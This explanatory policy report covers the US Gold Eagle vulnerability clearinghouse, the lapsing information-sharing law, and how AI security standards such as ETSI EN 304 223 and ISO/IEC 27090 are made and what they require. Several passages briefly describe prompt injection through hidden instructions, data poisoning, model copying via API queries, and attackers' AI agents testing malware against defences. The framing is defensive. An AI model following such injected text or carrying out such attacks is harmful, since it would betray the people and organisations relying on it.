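Setting up the clearinghouse was the most ambitious of these tasks. The White House (2026) announced it, under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the deadline, but it was already operating by then, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Treasury houses it, and CISA and the Department of War help run it. AI developers, open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The White House did not name any participating companies. One possible reason for the Treasury's lead role is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws.

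Gold Eagle works through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute runs. On VINCE, the person who found a flaw can discuss it privately with the affected software makers and the coordinators at CERT/CC. CISA was already using VINCE as its main tool for disclosing flaws.

Gold Eagle adds software for handling AI-generated reports in bulk. Suppose three banks use AI models to scan the same open-source library and each submits 50 reports. Gold Eagle's software is meant to merge the duplicates, remove the false alarms and rank the rest by urgency. CERT/CC can then contact the maintainer about perhaps ten real flaws, starting with the worst. A White House official told The Record that engineers from government and industry would work on the fixes together.

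Gold Eagle sends validated findings and advice on fixing them to software makers, federal agencies and infrastructure operators. In July its administrators were still building a way to distribute this information without leaks. The law firm Wiley's alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) points out that Gold Eagle doesn't replace other channels. CISA wants people with ordinary flaw reports to keep using VINCE, and a company under attack should report the attack through the usual incident channels.

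Officials have described Gold Eagle in very different terms. In July the White House promised a system to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before", but gave no figures for either. In a fact sheet on 14 August, CISA called it "a software capability" for taking in, validating and deduplicating reports. ExecutiveGov also reported that it augments VINCE. CISA's description is more modest and, judging by what the government has made public, more accurate.

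### What experts doubted

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked several specialists what they thought of Gold Eagle. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, said a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she thought CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports might wait for weeks or months. AI can sort reports quickly, but this would only move the backlog from maintainers to CERT/CC.

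Moussouris also doubted that the government could stop people from scanning the same software twice, since researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought federal agencies could more realistically stop duplicating one another's scans. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, said the worry about false reports was somewhat outdated because organisations have become much better at using AI to tell real flaws from invented ones. If he is right, one of Gold Eagle's main functions is already becoming less useful.

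Because VINCE stores details of so many unpatched flaws in one place, an intruder who got into it could learn about flaws in many products without breaking into each maker's systems. Splitting the information among many databases would reduce this risk but make duplicates harder to spot.

Others objected to having a new institution at all. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, said the private sector was already doing this work well and that the government should restore CISA's staff and its partnerships with industry. IBM and Red Hat have launched a coordination project called Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has one called Akrites, and Chainguard has Athena. California announced its own AI Cyber Defense Program in August. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell software security, which gives them an interest in keeping the government's role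 small. Lorenc nevertheless said he hoped to work with Gold Eagle, and he thought the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they could do about it.

Gold Eagle may help most by helping software users apply patches and protect machines that can't be patched. US agencies know which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, and few maintainers do. The agencies could use this knowledge to tell a utility which patch to install first, or how to protect a machine that can't be patched. When users write their own patch for an old version its maker no longer supports, the clearinghouse could tell everyone else running that version about the patch.

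In *When AI Finds a Software Flaw, Who Decides*, Schlangen (2026) asks when the maker of the affected software is told about a flaw. The president told the Treasury to consult the National Security Agency (NSA) in forming the clearinghouse. The NSA helps defend American systems but also spies on foreign ones, and an unpatched flaw can help it spy. A company deciding whether to report a flaw would want to know that nobody will delay warning the software's maker for the sake of spying. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* similarly concludes that the clearinghouse's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find.

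Moussouris advised the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody would know whether Gold Eagle had helped. Useful measures would be the number of valid flaws Gold Eagle received, the time from report to patch, and the share of affected organisations that installed the patch. As of early December 2026, the Treasury and CISA do not appear to have published any of these figures.

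### The 2015 information-sharing law

When a company tells the government or its competitors about a security problem, a customer might sue it over the disclosure, or a regulator might use the information against it. Congress reduced these risks in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called "CISA 2015", though it is older than the agency with the same initials). The law authorises companies to share threat information and protects them from liability when they follow its rules. According to Mondaq, it also protects their cooperation from antitrust claims, limits how regulators can use the information and restricts its release under freedom of information law.

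These protections have become unreliable because Congress keeps renewing the law for short periods. It lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again briefly from the end of January 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). Congress then extended it to 30 September, and later to 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035. Long-term renewal is stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

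If the law lapsed again, Gold Eagle could stay open and companies could still send it many kinds of reports, but they would lack the law's protection, and their lawyers might well advise them to wait. A senior White House official told The Record at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal. Wiley suggests that contracts with participants could provide some protection instead. A contract could, for example, commit the government to keep a report confidential, but it could not stop a lawsuit from an outsider who never signed it.

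It is uncertain how much sharing would stop. The earlier lapses are a poor guide because companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the law within weeks. Renewing the law would not remove every worry either. While it was in force, Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that giving flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. One difficulty is that protecting a bank for sharing a flaw does not necessarily protect it for leaving the flaw unfixed. If a bank reports a flaw in July and attackers exploit it in October, the report is a record that the bank knew about the flaw. On 12 November President Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it has not announced any new protection.

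### AI in attack and defence

Faster patching protects against only some attacks. *AI and Cybersecurity*, a November 2026 assessment by the Government Accountability Office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker reportedly got into devices with stolen credentials because the devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. Gold Eagle could not have prevented this because there was no faulty code to patch, but ordinary precautions such as strong passwords and multi-factor authentication would have.

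The GAO's other example involves more skill. In June 2026, investigators found that an attacker had built a laboratory where AI agents, systems that can use tools and carry out tasks on their own, tested malicious code against different security products. The agents took new attack techniques from published security research, tried them and reported which ones escaped detection. Defenders can run the same kind of experiment, and the GAO notes that they already use AI to find flaws in source code and search large amounts of network data for signs of an intruder.

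Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is disputed and may change with time. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because it reduces the time and expertise an attack requires. Giovanni Vigna, a computer scientist who co-wrote their publication, thinks investment and cooperation could later shift the advantage to defenders. Attackers have an early advantage partly because they need only one way in and can tolerate many failed attempts, whereas a defender who installs a faulty AI-written patch may shut down a hospital's records system.

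The GAO lists 16 policy options without recommending any. One is to require a person's approval before an AI system takes a consequential security action, such as disconnecting part of a network. This would prevent some serious mistakes but slow the response to an attack that unfolds in seconds. Another is to keep a simpler backup, such as fixed rules or a manual procedure, for when the AI fails. The GAO also suggests that staff keep practising current security skills, which they would need to run such a backup.

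The GAO found no widely accepted criteria for assessing how good generative AI is at cyberattack or defence, which makes it hard for buyers to compare AI security tools. A water company choosing between two tools advertised as finding flaws must either trust the sellers or run its own trial, which requires specialists it probably lacks.

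## How governments take part in writing AI security standards

A water company comparing two AI security tools would need criteria, which normally come from a standards committee. Governments want to influence what these committees write, but they seldom have their own vote. At ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards bodies, each country votes through its national standards body. Britain's BSI and America's ANSI are independent of government, while China's member is a government agency. British officials can try to shape a standard by arguing their case inside BSI, sending experts to the group that drafts it, or writing a text complete enough for the committee to use as its first draft.

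### From proposal to publication

A country that wants an international standard on, for example, testing AI systems for prompt injection submits a proposal through its national standards body. Under the rules in ISO/IEC (2026), the proposal must name a project leader and include a first draft, or at least an outline. The committee's participating members, the countries that have agreed to work and vote on its projects, normally have 12 weeks to decide. Two-thirds of those voting must approve the proposal, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also promise to provide experts.

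The experts write a working draft. Once they agree on it, the committee circulates it as a committee draft, and members have 8 to 16 weeks to comment. The comment period is the best time to change the technical content. The committee has to respond to every comment and may circulate several drafts before its chair decides that there is consensus. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group of stakeholders. The chair has to hear a determined opponent and try in good faith to resolve the objection, but can go ahead if that fails. The opponent can then appeal.

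Next, every national body, including those outside the committee, has 12 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical reasons don't count.

A draft can meet one condition and fail the other. If 30 participating members vote and 10 of them oppose the draft, it has the two-thirds support it needs, but it fails because more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 10 countries from outside the committee also vote in favour, the opponents make up exactly a quarter of the 40 votes, and the draft passes. A government whose draft is at risk of failing therefore has good reason to lobby countries that never attended a meeting.

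A draft that passes without technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise the national bodies have six weeks to vote again on a final draft whose technical content nobody can change.

The usual ballots and the shortest comment period add up to 38 weeks (12 + 8 + 12 + 6), or nearly nine months, not counting drafting. ISO (2026) told its members in May that from 5 October it would cancel projects that took more than 36 months to reach the final vote, though a project can get one extension of up to a year. From May 2027, each published standard will have a "stability date", which replaces ISO's periodic reviews. The committee will have to decide by that date whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard.

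### Who may propose, comment and vote

Companies, universities and government departments can join ETSI directly, so they can put ideas forward without going through a national body. According to ETSI's *Standards making process*, any four members can propose a standard if the relevant committee agrees. The committee can approve a technical specification by itself, but a European Standard also needs a vote of national standards organisations, which first hold national public consultations. CEN-CENELEC's members are national bodies, and according to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, interested parties cannot vote themselves.

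| Document | Who can propose it | Who can comment | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | National bodies, committees, some partner organisations, ISO and IEC leaders | National bodies and partner organisations | National bodies, with one vote each |
| ETSI technical specification | Four ETSI members | Committee members | The committee |
| ETSI European Standard | Four ETSI members, or the European Commission by request | Anyone, through a national enquiry | National bodies, by weighted vote |
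| CEN-CENELEC European Standard | Mainly national members and committees, or the Commission by request | Anyone, through a national enquiry | National members, by weighted vote |

In the weighted votes, large countries count for more than small ones. ETSI requires 71% of the weighted votes cast, and Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)* gives the same figure for CEN. Countries with 30% of the weight can therefore block a standard.

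Commenting on draft standards is easy, and CEN (2025) found that 31 national bodies, or 91% of its members, had an online platform for it. Groups that represent consumers, the environment and trade unions at European level can also submit formal opinions, but they cannot vote in ETSI or CEN. Non-profit partner organisations cannot vote in ISO or IEC either. Committees must treat these organisations' comments like those of a country, but only some of the organisations can propose new work.

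The EU changed its standardisation law in 2022 to limit foreign influence over standards that the Commission requests. CEN's *Voting policy* requires two counts for these standards, one of all members and one of only the members that the law covers. If the results differ, the second count decides. ETSI likewise leaves final approval of these standards to national bodies from EU member states. Britain can therefore vote on an ordinary ETSI European Standard, but not on the final approval of one that the Commission has requested.

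### From British guidance to a European Standard

ETSI's baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223, began as advice from two government agencies. CISA (2023) and Britain's NCSC released their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in November 2023, endorsed by 23 cybersecurity organisations. According to the NCSC, the supporters included agencies from 17 other countries. The list in ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* includes Japan, Nigeria and Singapore, but not China or India. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir contributed to the text, so industry influenced it before any standards committee saw it.

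Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then turned the guidelines into a draft code of practice with 12 principles. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* says that the draft uses "shall" and "should" as standards bodies do, which made the code easier to convert into a standard later. DSIT hoped to send a revised version to ETSI in September 2024 but did not publish it until the end of January 2025.

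| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA publish guidelines | 27 November 2023 | – |
| British consultation opens | 15 May 2024 | 5.6 |
| Consultation closes | 9 August 2024 | 2.8 |
| Britain publishes its code of practice | 31 January 2025 | 5.8 |
| ETSI completes its technical specification | 15 April 2025 | 2.4 |
| ETSI adopts the European Standard | 8 December 2025 | 7.8 |
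| Deadline for national adoption | 30 September 2026 | 9.7 |

The consultation drew 123 responses. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of those who answered the question supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it. DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on retiring or transferring AI systems, and replaced the term "data controller" because it already had a meaning in data protection law. It rejected requests to cover ethics, bias and safety.

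Respondents were less satisfied with the level of detail. Only 45% thought the code contained enough, 32% thought it did not, and the rest didn't know. DSIT wrote that a majority had found the detail sufficient, but 45% is not a majority. It responded to the complaint by commissioning an implementation guide from the software company Kainos. In its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), DSIT announced that it would send the code and the guide to ETSI.

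ETSI's committee on securing AI completed the specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), two and a half months after Britain published the code. The committee kept the structure of 13 principles, so it probably spent more time refining the British text than rethinking it.

The upgrade to a European Standard brought in the national bodies. They normally have 90 days to consult and vote, and they vote again over 60 days if their technical comments lead to changes. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) shows that the enquiry in Slovenia closed on 30 November 2025 and that ETSI adopted the standard eight days later. That left no time for a second vote, so the national bodies' review apparently led to few technical changes, if any. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) nevertheless calls the procedure rigorous and says that national bodies from more than 30 European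 countries gathered feedback.

Turning the guidelines into a European Standard took just over 24 months. The British government's part took 14 months and ETSI's took 10.

AI companies moved faster than both. OpenAI released four major models in 24 months. GPT-4o came out two days before the consultation opened, and o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering, came out a month after it closed. OpenAI released o3 the day after ETSI completed its specification, and GPT-5 four months before ETSI adopted the European Standard. Respondents to the consultation also had no experience of Anthropic's first public tool for letting a model operate a computer, which came out in October 2024.

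The effect of slow approval depends on what a standard contains. A rule that an AI system should have only the permissions it needs applies to new models as well as old ones, but a list of attacks to test, or a pass mark for resisting them, could be outdated before the national bodies vote on it. Committees can avoid this by writing general principles, but these give testers less to check.

### The ISO/IEC committees and their standard on AI threats

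ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, with a subcommittee for each part of the field. SC 27 handles security and privacy. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 27001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security. SC 42, which JTC 1 created in 2017, handles AI. It has written standards on terminology, how organisations should manage AI, and the robustness of neural networks. Germany's national body provides the secretariat for SC 27, and ANSI provides it for SC 42. A secretariat manages the timetable and circulates drafts, and must act neutrally.

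The security of AI systems concerns both subcommittees. SC 27 took on ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on threats to AI systems, but used SC 42's terminology. According to the *ISO/IEC 27090* page on ISO27001security, an independent commentary site, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. It has about a page on each, describing the attack, its possible consequences and ways to detect and limit it. Because the standard gives guidance rather than requirements, an auditor cannot certify a product against it.

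SC 27 began work on the standard in 2022. Comments on the committee draft closed in March 2024. ISO/IEC released the enquiry draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) in April 2025 and closed the vote on it that July. The final draft followed in March 2026, and ISO/IEC published the standard (ISO/IEC, 2026) on 14 October 2026.

Even if the project started on the last day of 2022, it took 38 months to reach the final draft and more than 45 to reach publication. Under the new 36-month limit, it would have needed an extension, and if it started early in 2022, even the extra year might not have been enough. The limit should make committees drop stalled projects. It could also end work on a useful standard that is late only because members still disagree about something important, although a committee can publish a technical specification while it works towards agreement.

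ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, written while the standard's final draft was awaiting publication, criticizes ISO's slow pace and notes that the project started in the year ChatGPT appeared. But it attributes much of the delay to the effort of getting so many people to agree on something worthwhile.

ISO27001security also criticises the published standard, ISO/IEC 27090, for concentrating on deliberate outside attacks and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and dishonest employees. A company that relied on this standard alone might prepare well for prompt injection but overlook an engineer who copies the model onto a memory stick. Other standards cover the omitted risks, and a narrow standard is easier to finish.

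### What governments gain and lose by each method

Britain gained speed and influence by writing the first draft. Amending a complete draft is easier than starting from nothing, and whoever writes the draft has already decided what the standard will cover. A government with a complete draft can also choose which standards body to approach. DSIT preferred ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast.

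This method can give one country's concerns too much weight. Of the organisations that told DSIT where they were from, 54% were in the UK and 7% in the rest of Europe. DSIT received about 84 responses from organisations, so at most about six came from the rest of Europe, where the text is now a European Standard. Some of the 84 responses came from trade associations with members in several countries. The national bodies could have voted the text down, but rejecting a finished draft is a much less precise way to influence a standard than helping to plan it.

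Some respondents saw no need for another standard. ETSI has partly answered them by mapping its requirements to NIST's and Singapore's guidance, which helps companies see where the documents overlap. techUK, which represents British technology companies, thought a code of practice should contain principles rather than prescriptive requirements, and it wanted to know whether this code might become law. Britain had already legislated on the security of connected consumer products after too few companies followed a voluntary code. But several respondents to DSIT's consultation asked it to make the AI requirements compulsory immediately.

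The United States usually lets industry lead. Under a 1990s law, federal agencies must use standards from private bodies where practical, and NIST supports those bodies with research, staff and meetings. NIST has extended this approach to AI agents with its AI Agent Standards Initiative. In 2025 it also began a trial of "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it writes after collecting views from anyone interested and then gives to a standards body, which can change them freely. Early subjects included testing AI systems and documenting models and datasets. This is close to the British method, except that NIST hands over its text before it has become national policy.

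Companies are more likely to follow a standard that they helped to write, and their engineers can tell a committee which requirements would work in practice. ECIPE's *In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, from a think tank that favours open markets, also warns of the danger of political control of standards, especially by China. But a government that waits for industry will get only what industry can agree on. If none of the large developers wants to publish how often attacks on its models succeed, a committee made up mostly of developers is unlikely to require it. A zero draft can at least include such a requirement, so that companies have to argue for removing it.

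The European Commission can ask for a standard on a subject that companies would rather avoid, and it can refuse to cite the standard in the Official Journal if the text is inadequate. Companies also have a strong reason to care about the work, because following a harmonised standard gives them a legal advantage. But this makes the process slower and more political, and the standards for the EU AI Act are late.

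The Commission's choice of standards body also affects a standard's legal effect. Cadzow (2025), writing as chair of ETSI's AI security committee, noted in *A view from ETSI TC SAI* that the Commission had not invited ETSI to work on its request for AI Act standards. The committee had a security specification ready in April 2025, but it wrote EN 304 223 through the procedure for its members' own proposals. ETSI presents the standard as support for the Act's cybersecurity provisions. A company can use it as evidence of good practice, but following it does not create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

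China's government has the most direct control, because the state oversees TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards. Officials can plan standards and regulations together and order work that no company would propose. If they misjudge a technical question, however, companies and researchers have less power to stop them, and foreign firms may suspect that a requirement favours their Chinese rivals. The government also lacks this control in ISO, where China has one vote, like any other country, and must persuade others to support its draft.

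### Who sits on the committees and what it costs

Critics of standards bodies argue that companies use the committees to write their own rules. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members it had identified on CEN-CENELEC's AI committee worked for companies or consultancies. This committee deals with AI in general, and comparable figures for the security committees are hard to find. ECIPE reports that companies from the EU made up 28% of members in 2022, and American companies 21%, at 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network standards. These figures don't show how many members speak for consumers or small firms.

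Companies are so prominent partly because taking part requires money and time. ETSI charges annual contributions, and large companies pay more and have more votes in membership ballots. Its standards are free to read, whereas the draft of ISO/IEC 27090 cost at least €74.40 in Germany. For most participants, though, time is the greatest burden. An expert who gives one day a week to a project for three years spends about 140 working days on it, or more than seven months of full-time work. A consumer group with five employees cannot spare someone for that long, as Microsoft easily can.

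Following a committee's whole programme takes even more effort. Cadzow counted 16 publications in about the first 18 months of ETSI's committee on securing AI, or roughly one every five weeks. A small organisation can comment on one or two of these, but the people who attended the meetings have already settled a draft's structure and scope by the time it reaches public enquiry.

There is good reason to have companies on a standards committee. The engineers who run large AI systems see attacks that outsiders never hear about, and they know which defences slow a product down or annoy its users. Without them, a committee might require something impossible, such as immunity to prompt injection. This knowledge is also the usual argument for letting companies outnumber everyone else, but it is a much weaker reason for that. Academics and government agencies also find serious flaws in AI systems,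 and a company's engineer may know that a safeguard works and still oppose it because of the cost.

Membership counts show that companies have the opportunity to weaken a standard, but not that they have done so. A public record of who asked for each change and what the committee decided would be better evidence. ISO and IEC require their committees to answer every comment, but they circulate the answers to members, not the public. ETSI makes information about its technical discussions available to its members. DSIT published percentages and broad themes from its consultation, which do not show whether a particular company persuaded it to soften a requirement.

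Governments can also fund a more balanced mix of participants in standards work. The EU subsidises organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. ETSI has to report every year on how far such groups take part (ETSI, 2025). If a subsidy let a consumer organisation employ an AI security specialist for several years, the specialist could attend drafting meetings and propose requirements before the committee had agreed on the text.

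## What the European baseline standard for AI security requires

EN 304 223, which ETSI developed from Britain's code of practice, is 16 pages long, and its requirements take up six of them. The requirements cover AI models and systems that people will use, including generative AI and other systems built on deep neural networks. They are not meant for systems that academics build purely for research, but they would apply if a university later put such a system on its admissions website.

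### Who has duties under the standard

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a companion to the standard, includes the example of a local council whose chatbot advises residents on planning applications and handles them. The council builds the chatbot on a large language model that it rents from a technology company.

The technology company is a "developer" because it created the model. The council is also a developer, because it adapted the model for its own system, and a "system operator", because it runs the chatbot. The council's records department might be a "data custodian", which controls who can use the data and keeps it intact. Nearly all the duties fall on these three roles. Residents and staff who use the chatbot are "end-users", a role that exists mainly so that the others have to inform and protect them. A neighbour who never uses the chatbot is an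 example of the last role, "affected entities", which ETSI confusingly defines as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems.

The European Standard has 72 provisions, numbered the same way as the 72 "trackable principles" that ETSI (2025) counted in the technical specification that preceded it. Forty-nine provisions contain at least one requirement ("shall"). The other 23 contain only recommendations ("should"), so a company can ignore them and still claim to follow the standard.

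| Phase | Principle | Provisions | With a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 5 | 4 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | 9 | 8 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 7 | 5 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 7 | 6 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 6 | 5 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 6 |
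| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 6 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 6 | 2 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | 4 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | 4 | 1 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 2 |

Every provision on the supply chain contains a requirement, but only three of the ten on testing and monitoring do. This is surprising because weaknesses in AI systems are often discovered only when someone tries to exploit them.

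### The five phases

In the design phase, developers and operators must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess the risks of granting them. If the council's chatbot only told residents how their applications were progressing, it would need permission to read the planning database but not to change it. A resident could not then use a hidden instruction to get an extension approved. David C of the NCSC recommends the same defence against prompt injection.

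Developers and operators must also design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". No product based on a large language model could meet this requirement if it were read literally, since none is immune to prompt injection. But ETSI also accepts that AI systems will remain riskier than other software even with safeguards. A developer who can't resolve a threat must tell the operator, who must tell the users. For example, the technology company might warn the council that text hidden in a site plan could mislead the model, and the council would then have to warn residents. Prompt injection is named in the standard's introduction but in none of its 72 provisions, so readers have to recognise it as a kind of adversarial attack.

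The development phase has 31 provisions, more than any other phase. One requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for model components they share. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one number in the file produces a different code. A software company that downloads a model to detect fraudulent payments can compute the hash of its copy and compare it with the developer's. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the file since the developer computed the hash, although the training data may have been poisoned before that.

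Developers who train a model on public data must document how they got it, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI explains that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the time of collection. If a news site announced that intruders had altered its pages between 3 and 9 May, a developer that had recorded collection times could check whether it copied any pages that week. One that had recorded only the site's name would meet the requirement but might have to treat everything from that site as suspect.

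Developers who let other software use a model through an application programming interface (API) must protect the model against attacks through the API. For example, they might limit how often each customer can query the model. This slows down attackers, who can approximately copy a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers.

At deployment, the council would have to tell residents where and how it will use and store their data, including whether employees will read their conversations or developers will use them to retrain the model. It would also have to explain the chatbot's limitations and how it might fail. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers and operators help users during and after a security incident, under a procedure agreed in their contracts.

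Once the system is running, developers must provide security updates "where possible" and have plans for when they can't. Operators must log what the system and its users do. Analysing the logs is only recommended, so the council could meet the standard by keeping a year of logs that nobody reads. Those logs would help investigators after a break-in but wouldn't help anyone notice it. The standard also recommends treating a major update as a new model and repeating the security tests. A strict assessor might require this anyway, since developers must test every model they release.

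An operator or developer who shuts down a system must involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. This is sensible, because attackers can sometimes work out private details of the training data from a model's outputs, even an old one on a forgotten server. The other end-of-life provision is badly worded. It requires a company that transfers or shares ownership of a model to "securely dispose of these assets", which can't include the copy it is handing over. ETSI presumably wants a seller to delete any copies it keeps, but a company that shares a model and continues to use it couldn't do that.

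### How an assessor would check a provision

Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post written for the British government, describes the requirements as "clear, testable". Some of them are, because an assessor can quickly find out whether a company has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, or hashes for its model files. An assessor would find it harder to check that developers have met the requirement to test, as part of a security assessment process, all the models, applications and systems they release.

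An assessor checking the council's chatbot would probably ask for a description of the process, the test plan and the results. She would compare the version the council tested with the one now running, because a test of an older model is poor evidence about the current one. She might repeat some of the attacks and ask what the council did about those that succeeded. Useful evidence would include the testers' report, the raw logs and a record of repairs. A report from independent testers would be more convincing, but the standard only recommends using them.

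Suppose the testers tried to mislead the chatbot 500 times and succeeded 10 times. The standard has no pass mark, so the assessor must decide whether a 2% success rate is acceptable. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts at that rate has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64). That risk may be tolerable if the chatbot can only quote public planning rules, but not if it can approve a building.

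Another assessor might reasonably conclude that the results don't matter, since this provision requires only that the council test the system. She could fail the chatbot for its poor results only under the broader requirements on withstanding attacks and managing risks. Even these leave room for argument, because operators can consider the cost of safeguards and their own tolerance for risk. A council willing to accept more risk could therefore justify weaker protection than its neighbour.

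### Companion documents and certification

The 74-page companion guide is much longer than the standard. For each provision, it describes the threats, suggests measures for four kinds of AI project and lists further reading. To meet the provision on staff training, for example, a company building a fraud detector might teach its staff about data poisoning and model theft, while a small organisation developing an open model could study public guidance on its own. Companies may use other methods. ETSI also explains that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

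The guide does not cover how to verify that a system conforms, which ETSI assigned to a separate specification, TS 104 216. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it as still in development, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since.

There also appears to be no certification scheme for EN 304 223 yet. ETSI intends its guide to inform future schemes, and Hall mentions conformity assessment as a way to encourage adoption. For now, a company can assess itself or hire a consultant, but it can't show customers a recognised certificate.

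Two existing services are easy to confuse with such a certificate. AIQI Consortium's *ETSI EN 104 223 Course* teaches the 13 principles and 72 provisions but does not assess products. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, has accredited BSI to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. That certification shows that a company manages AI in an organised way, but not that its chatbot meets ETSI's security requirements.

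Any certificate for an AI system could go out of date quickly, because developers often update and retrain their models. ETSI (2026) has published a specification, TS 104 008, for automated and continuous conformity assessment because it considers occasional audits no longer enough. Software can easily check every hour that logging is switched on, but it would struggle to judge whether a company had investigated its suppliers thoroughly.

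### What Cyber Essentials shows about baselines

EN 304 223 is too new for anyone to know whether organisations that follow it suffer less harm. Britain has more experience with Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for ordinary computer security that began in June 2014. Its five groups of controls cover firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection and security updates. The basic certificate requires a self-assessment that an outside body verifies, and Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests. Both certificates last a year.

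Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the British government, reviews two technical studies of the controls. In one, the controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. In the other, researchers identified 137 vulnerabilities at 20 small and medium-sized companies, and the controls fully mitigated 69% of them and partially mitigated another 29%. These results are good reasons to use the controls, but they don't show that a certificate makes a company more likely to use them.

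Insurance data come closer to measuring harm. The evaluation cites an NCSC finding that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, published by IASME, the company that runs the scheme, gives a later figure of 92%. In October 2024, a minister used the 92% figure in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* to argue that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security.

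The 92% figure doesn't prove that certification prevents claims, because organisations choose whether to get certified. Careful ones may be more likely to do so, which could explain part or all of the difference. Suppose 100 uncertified companies make ten claims and 100 certified companies make two, which is 80% fewer. If the certified companies were already careful enough to make only five claims without the scheme, certification prevented three of those five, a reduction of 60%. If they would have made only two anyway, it prevented none. If certified companies would have made half as many claims as uncertified ones without the scheme, as in the first case, the 92% figure would become a reduction of 84%.

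There is some evidence that certified organisations would have been careful without the Cyber Essentials scheme. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that had or used to have a certificate and 516 that never had one. It asked the first group how fully they would have applied each control without the scheme, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. If they were right, the controls may have prevented many attacks, but little of that was due to the scheme. However, people may overestimate what they would have done, as the evaluation notes. Certified organisations were also more than twice as likely to use the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 (26% against 11%), but some adopted it after Cyber Essentials, so the scheme may partly explain the difference.

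Other evidence suggests that self-selection is not the whole explanation. The most common main reason users gave for first getting certified was that government contracts required it (35%). These organisations did not necessarily care more about security. They may even have attracted more attackers because they handled government data, in which case a simple comparison would understate the benefit. St James's Place, a wealth management company, requires Cyber Essentials Plus throughout its network of partner firms, so certification there does not depend on which firms choose it. According to IASME, the company reports about 80% fewer security incidents and credits the scheme's controls. This is the company's own account, and other changes at the same time may have helped.

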